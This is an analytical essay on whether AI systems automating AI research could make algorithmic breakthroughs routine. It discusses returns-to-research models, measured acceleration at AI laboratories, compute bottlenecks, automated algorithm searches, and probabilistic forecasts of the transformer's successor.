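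Suppose 100 researchers double a technology's efficiency in a year, and each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. If the team stays at 100, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. If the team grows to 200 and then to 400, efficiency doubles every year, but the three doublings take 100, 200 and 400 person-years of work. Someone who saw only the efficiency figures would think ideas were as easy to find as ever. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can even speed up while ideas get harder to find, if enough researchers work in parallel and share what they learn.

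Economists usually describe this with an equation like the following:

g = θE^λ / A^β

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. The yearly growth rate of A is g, research effort is E, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

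In a field that grows steadily, the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. For chips, r was about 5, since density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s while research effort doubled roughly four times. This didn't lead to runaway progress, because people still had to design each new generation of chips.

AI systems that do research might make breakthroughs in AI software routine. If they did all the research, doubling the software's efficiency would let a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips, so research effort would grow in proportion to efficiency. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and λ were 1.

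| Returns parameter | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and the acceleration fades. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

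Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI shows that published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. The estimates depend heavily on how fast software has been improving, which nobody knows well. If research effort has grown threefold a year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 1, and a tenfold gain implies an r of 2.1. Ho reports Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's argument that the usual assumption of threefold gains is too low, which would make an explosion more likely.

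Scale-dependent improvements have the opposite effect, because their benefits shrink if training compute stops growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r. An estimate of 2.1 would drop to 1.05, barely above the threshold.

The equation also treats research effort as one quantity, although experiments need chips as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four laboratories to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute. They found that it can in one version of their model, but that each is of little use without the other in a version where experiments grow along with the leading models. If the second version is right, millions of AI researchers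 with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

The available forecasts are imprecise. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the feedback from better AI to faster research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the numbers behind the calculation as a first draft. They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, which is the most important link for this question.

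*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This result is compatible with the previous one, which describes the AI of 2026, because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated.

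None of these models separates breakthroughs from small improvements. If AI made both arrive 2.5 times as often, a field that had one breakthrough every five years would have one every two years, which could reasonably be called routine. If AI mostly sped up the small improvements, efficiency could grow just as fast while breakthroughs stayed rare.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

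That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models show the result doesn't depend only on the jump that came with Mythos, and says that adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

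METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was late to scale up reasoning training, AI's share could be much smaller.

Doubling the pace of progress would take far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

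1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If methods had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute growth stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Better methods depend on experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally and research compute doesn't change, labour's contribution enters as a square root, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
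3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12, which fits. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people presumably still find it hard to judge their own speed.

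A boost of this kind is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a fourfold boost, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, considered a boost that large very unlikely at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Code output is a weaker measure because some of the extra code may have little value. A researcher at METR (2026) estimated in July that an eightfold rise in the code written per person at Anthropic implied a boost of more than a factor of 2.

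In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that, working alone, its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

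Doubling the success rate matters more for long projects than for short ones. If a small project has four such tasks and success on each is independent, the chance that agents finish it without help rises from 0.3% to 4.5%. With an 80% success rate on each task, it would be 41%. The share of whole projects that AI can do alone could therefore stay negligible for a long time and then rise quickly.

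These figures don't show who chose the projects. Monitoring a training run is very different from deciding that a translation system could do without recurrence. But the lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches that Llion Jones describes were only the start of the transformer. Its inventors then had to build and tune the system to find out whether the idea worked. If agents can do the building and tuning in a day, people can try stranger ideas without losing much time when one fails.

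### The cost of the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic's research has accelerated but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments, not for training its final models. If AI doubles each researcher's productivity, that alone makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. But more ideas are then waiting to be tested, so each extra chip is worth more to the laboratory. If chips still cost the same, the laboratory does best to double its research compute too, which speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together, the two changes double the pace of progress, with labour contributing 55% of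 the gain and compute 45% when measured in logarithms.

If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%. Without extra compute, AI would have had to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

The weak point is the assumption that chips cost the same however many the company wants. Chips used for experiments can't train the next model or serve customers, so their real cost probably rises as the company uses more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives Tadepalli's answer that the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%. The equation gives the same figure. A rise that steep seems unlikely, though not impossible when the whole industry is short of chips.

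*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tadepalli's explanation holds only if research compute has grown faster than before, because the earlier, slower pace already included steady growth. The spending total doesn't show whether that happened. Anthropic may well have moved chips from other uses to experiments, which wouldn't change the total.

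Part of the disagreement is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made them worth buying, someone could fairly credit AI with the gain from those experiments as well as from its labour. The distinction between labour and compute matters more for predicting future progress. Laboratories can multiply AI labour much faster than they can build data centres, so if experiments supply nearly half of the gain, the rate of breakthroughs can't rise as fast as the number of AI researchers. In this model, ten times as much labour with the same research compute would make progress only 3.5 times as fast, and less than that if labour and compute are poor substitutes.

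### What automated searches have found

AI systems already look for better algorithms without a person proposing each change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a way to score it. A language model suggests edits, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for later edits. After many rounds, the program may be much better than any people have written.

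AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. It also sped up a core calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Reducing training time to a tenth would take about 230 successive cuts of that size.

Later systems have produced larger gains of the same sort. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to launch and monitor the training of a small model that helps a large one generate text faster, and the result raised efficiency by more than 15%. The company Hiverge used an AI system to cut the 2.59-second record for training a small image-recognition network by about 23%. Nine successive cuts of that size would make training about ten times faster, but each one alone is a refinement.

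Searches for new architectures have a longer history and a similar record. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to rewrite the transformer's basic operations. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, the result matched the original with about a quarter of the compute. The two most useful changes, squaring the output of a standard function and adding a short convolution to the queries, keys and values, were small. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), a team of Chinese researchers had language models propose, code and test new designs. The team ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 designs that beat the best existing ones of their type. All were variations on linear attention, and the largest had a few hundred million parameters. Many improvements found at that size fail to carry over to bigger models.

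METR's *Q* (August 2026), a survey of public records, examined whether AI had sped up discovery as a whole. It found that AI had clearly sped up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 39 flaws in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. For algorithms, METR looked at seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration. The table shows five of these records.

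| Record | Recent progress | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular new records since September 2025 | Five of the improvements |
| Small image network, training time | Latest recognised record about 23% faster | Set that record |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% speed-up |
| Gurobi optimisation software | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% | None credited |
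| Theoretical cost of multiplying large grids of numbers | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple model could improve on the best known results for every optimisation problem they tried, at trivial cost. Perhaps people spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or perhaps algorithms are harder for language models. Jerry Tworek of Core Automation was reassured that the nanoGPT contestants had gained so little from using so much AI.

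The public record is a poor guide to what happens inside the laboratories, though, because they have good reason to keep algorithmic discoveries secret and at least one has weakened its public models for this kind of work. Anthropic limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with building the most advanced language models, so a contestant who uses it is testing something less capable than what Anthropic's own researchers have. The survey also predates the strongest models of late 2026. It is good evidence that AI hadn't transformed public algorithm research by August, but it provides little evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI now.

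### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

A year and a half before that survey, people were still asking why language models had made no discoveries. Mathematics then changed quickly. By August 2026, METR counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations built from polynomials, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable showed to be false in three or more dimensions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its own work on the hypothesis, in which a non-mathematician on staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model.

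In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than new methods for training AI. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step on an ordinary computer, so a model can try thousands of proofs, discard the bad ones and learn from the good ones. But nobody can be sure that a new training method works at full scale without a training run that costs as much as a frontier model.

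How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training runs would then cost the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | $140 |
| 10²² | $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million |

A 2% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance and may vanish in a larger model, so a laboratory could need several expensive runs to trust it. A tenfold improvement would stand out in a $14,000 run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already a factor of hundreds at about that scale. Testing 10,000 ideas once each would cost $140 million, and testing each with ten different settings, to give it a fair chance, would cost $1.4 billion. That is a lot for a university but less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending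 on compute. The cost of checking is therefore a stronger argument against automating small improvements than against automating breakthroughs.

AI systems that do research would still miss some breakthroughs. Writing out intermediate steps helped the large models of 2022 but did little for small ones, so a search that tested only small models would have rejected the idea behind reasoning training. Other methods, such as the way to learn from experience that Tworek is looking for, might show their benefits only after months of use. The analogy with mathematics is weak for ideas like these.

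The nanoGPT speedrun also suggests that quick checking isn't enough on its own. An entry takes only minutes to check, yet AI has changed the speedrun less than it has changed mathematics. One possible reason is that contestants have already found most of the improvements possible with a small model, whereas mathematics has an almost unlimited supply of open problems. Another is that companies have trained their models far more heavily on mathematics.

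The two fields also differ in how well their problems are defined. Mathematicians had stated the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before AI existed, so a model working on either one started with a clear goal. AI research has clear measures of success, such as loss, but nobody has written down a list of the architectures worth trying. A sceptic could reasonably say that AI has yet to show it can pose the right questions, even though it has shown it can answer hard ones.

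The history of the transformer weakens this objection. Its inventors mostly combined recent ideas, and the problem they worked on, translation, had a standard test. A system that can draw on the whole literature and try thousands of combinations seems well suited to that kind of breakthrough, but less suited to one that starts with a new goal or a new measure of success.

### Altman's bet

Sam Altman is betting that researchers can find another gain as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, and in 2026 he added that models are now good enough to help find it. The first claim is a guess about what remains undiscovered, and automation can't produce a better architecture if none exists. The second is easier to support. Agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of the short research tasks they get, and many cheap experiments could plausibly turn up an architecture with a tenfold advantage. Altman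 also sells these models and needs investors to pay for the next ones, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself.

Learning to use a new method might take longer than finding it. Today's models understand the transformer so well because they learned from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote about it. Forethought argues that a method invented by AI would have no such material, and current models need far more examples than a person does to master something new. AI systems could therefore fall behind human experts on the transformer's successor, even if they match them on the transformer itself.

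Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects laboratories to be able to overcome this problem, for instance by having AI write the missing examples. It also notes that they may avoid the problem by not pursuing promising new methods. If a laboratory's AI systems were much better at improving transformers than at anything else, it would have another reason to keep working on transformers.

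## How can the next breakthrough be forecast?

Altman's bet on a better architecture has no deadline, so nobody could ever show that he lost. A checkable forecast needs a date and a probability. Past breakthroughs are a natural starting point for estimating that probability, but the result depends heavily on which ones the forecaster counts.

### Counting past breakthroughs

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of λ a year. If someone knew λ, the chance of seeing none in the next t years would be e^(−λt). Nobody knows it, but the record makes some values more plausible than others. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, turn such a record into a forecast as follows:

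1. Before looking at the record, give each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. This starting assumption, or prior, makes a rate between one a year and one a decade exactly as likely as a rate between one a decade and one a century. The forecast also comes out the same whether people count in days or in years.
2. If n breakthroughs came in the past T years, multiply each weight by the chance of that record, which is proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). The weights are now proportional to λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT).
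3. Average e^(−λt) using these weights. The result, (T/(T + t))ⁿ, is the chance of no breakthrough in the next t years.

The chance of at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (T/(T + t))ⁿ

In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander used the simplest case of this to answer people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The last advance as large as the transformer was the transformer itself, nine years ago, so n is 1 and T is 9. The chance of a successor is therefore 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen. He concludes that even people who insist on a new paradigm should allow a one-in-four chance that it arrives within three to five years.

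A forecast based on one event is extremely imprecise. The same formula gives a 5% chance that the transformer's successor arrives within six months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 171 years.

Counting more events narrows the range, but the forecaster then has to decide which events to count. Alexander lists six landmarks that led to today's models: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), human feedback (2022) and written-out reasoning (2024). The table applies the formula to several versions of the record, including the seven ideas since backpropagation drawn from the history of the field.

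| Events counted | n | T (years) | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer alone | 1 | 9 | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| Alexander's six landmarks since 1950 | 6 | 76 | 14% | 32% | 52% |
| His four landmarks since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 38% | 66% | 86% |
| The same four without deep learning | 3 | 16 | 30% | 56% | 77% |
| Seven ideas since 1986 | 7 | 40 | 29% | 56% | 79% |

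People who agree on the date of every landmark could therefore put the chance of a breakthrough within five years anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The landmarks also differ greatly in size. By the tenfold standard, the best candidates since 2017 are the transformer and reasoning training. Counting both gives a 59% chance over five years, which falls to 36% if the transformer only marks the start of the period and isn't counted as a breakthrough.

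A window that opens with a breakthrough is certain to contain one, so the opening event provides no information about the rate, which is a good reason to leave it out of the count. But if we leave out the transformer, no events remain, and the formula gives a zero chance of a successor for ever. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by adding one imaginary event. Alexander's 25% depends entirely on that addition, which would also raise the 2010 figure back to 66%. However, Sevilla and Erdil leave the imaginary event out of some of their own worked examples, and they warn that it makes forecasts too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

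All these figures also assume a constant rate, which fits Alexander's list badly. Four of his six landmarks fall in the last 16 of 76 years, and a constant rate would give only about a 2% chance of so many coming so late. (This figure exaggerates the poor fit a little, because the 2010 cut-off comes from the list itself.) Either breakthroughs have become more frequent or people remember recent ones better. Memory probably explains much of the clustering, since the list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, convolutional networks and the LSTM all date from those years.

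When n is 1, the formula is the same as the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. Gott argued that people usually don't observe a thing at a special moment in its history. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* grants the rule "a grain of truth" but denies that it works universally. This objection has some force for AI, because research effort is growing so fast that 2026 may well be a special moment. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects that such rules treat events as independent, although each improvement in technology may make the next one more likely.

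### More researchers and inherited compute

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula suggests. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but fields also gain researchers, and he thinks these effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do research too.

The forecast depends heavily on how much the growing difficulty of finding ideas offsets the growth in research effort. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about 27% a year from 2017 to 2025. If research effort has grown at that rate since 2017 and keeps doing so, the next five years will contain 2.6 times as much research as the past nine. If ideas don't get harder to find, we can measure T and t in research effort instead of years, and the five-year chance estimated from the transformer alone doubles from 36%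 to 72%. The chance stays at 36% if ideas get harder to find as fast as effort grows, and falls if they get harder faster than that.

The evidence on computer chips fits Alexander's assumption fairly well, since chips improved at a steady pace while the number of researchers multiplied. But chips improved through many steps, so their history is a weak guide to how often a field produces an advance as large as the transformer.

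Alexander also expects a new method to produce results sooner than the transformer did. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory willing to commit to a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. Moonshot moved quickly from a small hybrid to Kimi K3, which supports his view, although K3 kept most of the transformer. Developers of a less familiar design would have to relearn how to keep large training runs stable, and extra chips would speed up only part of that work.

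Alexander also claims that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale, which undermines the calculation. If he is right, the nine years without a successor are partly due to a lack of trying, and the date of the next paradigm depends mostly on when scaling stops working. He expects only a few months of confusion at that point, but it would be that brief only if one of the laboratories' existing proposals works.

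### What experts think is missing

A count of past events leaves out everything researchers know about the problem. Many of them can name something today's models lack, but they name different things.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said around the start of 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and mentioned continual learning and long-term memory among the gaps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise far worse than people do, and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

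Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus want bigger changes. As Alexander describes them, both think the field went wrong with large language models. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, and he works on systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes. Marcus thinks deep learning has to be combined with something else, and he has long favoured explicit symbols and rules.

The forecast depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are missing. If the transformer is the only past breakthrough counted, the chance of at least k breakthroughs within t years is (t/(9 + t))ᵏ. Over five years, this is 36% for one breakthrough and 13% for two. The median wait is 9 years for one and about 22 for two, so Hassabis's "one or two" covers two very different forecasts. These figures also assume that the next breakthroughs will be the ones AGI needs. Researchers could instead find an architecture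 ten times as efficient as the transformer that still can't learn after its release.

In a large survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before the advances of the past year and a half. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous, because people could disagree about whether a new kind of reinforcement learning is a current approach or a breakthrough.

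Researchers have been badly wrong about a similar question. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, and their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, came in November 2026, about 27 years earlier than the median estimate. As far as outsiders know, the AI involved did not use a replacement for the transformer. It's reasonable, then, to put less confidence in experts' claims that a task needs a new paradigm.

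Their doubts could still be right about other abilities. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers from smaller companies. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news article by 张 on the interview, reports that John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI may outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in three or four years. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, was more concerned about the method. He suggested transformers with reinforcement learning may be far from the best learner a chip could run. If so, progress could stall because it needs a fundamentally new method that today's AI can't invent.

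O'Neill compares this to Moore's law, which looks like a smooth curve but depended on many separate inventions. If AI's recent trend also depends on a supply of inventions, it will continue only as long as the supply does, which is a reason not to simply extend the trend. But chipmakers kept finding the inventions they needed for decades, so the comparison is also a reason to doubt that AI will stall.

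### Pachocki's 2027 and Erdil's 2040

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has raised the possibility of an earlier date. According to overfeed.news, he wrote in his November 2026 post on loss that "we could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that Pachocki thinks AI itself would contribute to the discoveries. Pachocki's statement is weaker than a prediction, because someone could write it whether they put the chance at 5% or 40%.

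Pachocki can see unpublished methods and results, so his view deserves some weight. But he was also arguing that the industry urgently needs shared safety standards, and that argument is more persuasive if large advances are close.

In his post, he more specifically expects models to gain further transformative capabilities when their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best-known result so far came from a model with a loss of about 0.76. Closing the gap would take five or six months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or roughly three years at the earlier pace. Reaching that range in 2027 wouldn't confirm the avalanche, because larger training runs and cleaner data also reduce loss. OpenAI would have to show that new methods saved a large amount of compute on their own.

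In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work. He put the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress happen in months without more chips or data. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long feedback loop.

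A slow forecast for full automation doesn't have to mean few breakthroughs. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects many sudden new capabilities over a decade and gives the arrival of reasoning models as an example. His argument is that the human brain proves that a better learning algorithm exists, and that people can estimate how much computation it might take to find one:

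1. By early 2025, AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total.
2. Evolution found the brain's algorithm, and physical limits suggest that it used much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to do so.
3. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between these limits on a logarithmic scale, the search covers 15 to 19 factors of ten.
4. Developers' total should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them. The chance of success by then is between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16–20%.

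Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because a worse algorithm with more computing power could also match the brain. The weakest step is spreading the probability evenly over so wide a range. If evolution's search was equivalent to only 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the same calculation gives 21–30%.

One advantage of this method over counting past breakthroughs is that it measures the search by computation used instead of years passed. But it estimates the chance of finding an algorithm as good as the brain's, and the next breakthrough could be far more modest.

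### How well have AI forecasters done?

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected in 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

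| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
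| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, underestimated revenue but overestimated the pace of most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

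Other forecasters did well over shorter periods. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result 82%.

These results are of limited use for predicting breakthroughs, which is a different task from forecasting benchmark scores. A benchmark score depends on compute, data, engineering and many methods at once, so a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which of them will improve. Someone could have predicted the FrontierMath score for 2025 almost perfectly with no idea what the laboratories were inventing.

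Benchmarks also give forecasters far more practice, because dozens of scores come out every year, while breakthroughs come a few times a decade at most. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10% every year and another puts it at 40%. Three years without a breakthrough would be 73% likely under the first estimate and 22% likely under the second, which favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 3.4.

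Todd's account of his own errors shows how inventions can upset even a good trend forecast. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Reasoning training probably caused much of that acceleration, so Todd underestimated the effects of a breakthrough that had already happened, and predicting one that hasn't happened yet is harder.

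Todd's findings are also only weak evidence for a higher arrival rate of breakthroughs. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but the extra progress could have come from scaling up reasoning training or from better data.

If we apply Todd's rule about company leaders to Pachocki's remark, "as soon as 2027" becomes between 2027 and early 2030. But the rule comes from predictions about products and capabilities, which companies can often achieve by spending more. They have less control over when someone has a new idea.

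People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Anyone who is 90% sure that the next breakthrough will come between, say, 2028 and 2031 is probably making the same mistake.

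AI systems might eventually do better. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how much of this skill carries over to unusual questions. Questions about an unknown invention are especially hard to write because they must describe it well enough for people to recognise it later. It would be easier to ask whether a particular new method that saves compute in small models will still do so in a model a thousand times larger. Questions like that come up often and get clear answers within months, so people and AI systems could build a track record on them.

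### The Frankle and Rush wager

The best-known public bet on the transformer's future ends on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that "Transformer-like" models would still lead then on most of the tasks researchers use to test language processing.

In August 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, gave Frankle a 56% chance of winning, and this had risen to 64% by April 2026. With less than a month to go, the 98% forecast on Metaculus looks much more accurate, since no leading model is known to work without attention.

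Some of the disagreement is about what "Transformer-like" means. A Manifold trader asked how the bet would treat hybrids such as Jamba. Most people would probably count them for Frankle. If a judge counted them for Rush instead, it could be impossible to tell who won, because the companies with the highest scores keep their designs secret.

A win for Frankle would be weak evidence about how often breakthroughs arrive. BERT, which broke records on many language tests, came about 16 months after the transformer was published. A successor that spread equally fast would need to have been published before September 2025 for Rush to win. The bet also excludes advances that don't change the architecture, such as reasoning training.

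### Better signs than adoption

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will speed up or level off. It also warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same data differently. Forecasters can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what would count as a breakthrough and how to measure it.

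Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, identify two promising sources of a large advance. One is better training data, which developers could generate with AI or get by pruning what they already have. The other is an algorithm that either needs less computation than the transformer or learns more from each training step. They expect small models to dominate if only one of these improves, and ever-larger models to remain important if both do.

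These two kinds of progress can raise a benchmark score by the same amount, so a laboratory that wants to identify breakthroughs has to test each kind separately, as Patel and Han did with public models.

Scaling exponents could give the earliest warning of a breakthrough. The exponent is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart of compute against the loss above its lowest possible level. A steeper slope indicates an improvement whose benefit grows with compute.

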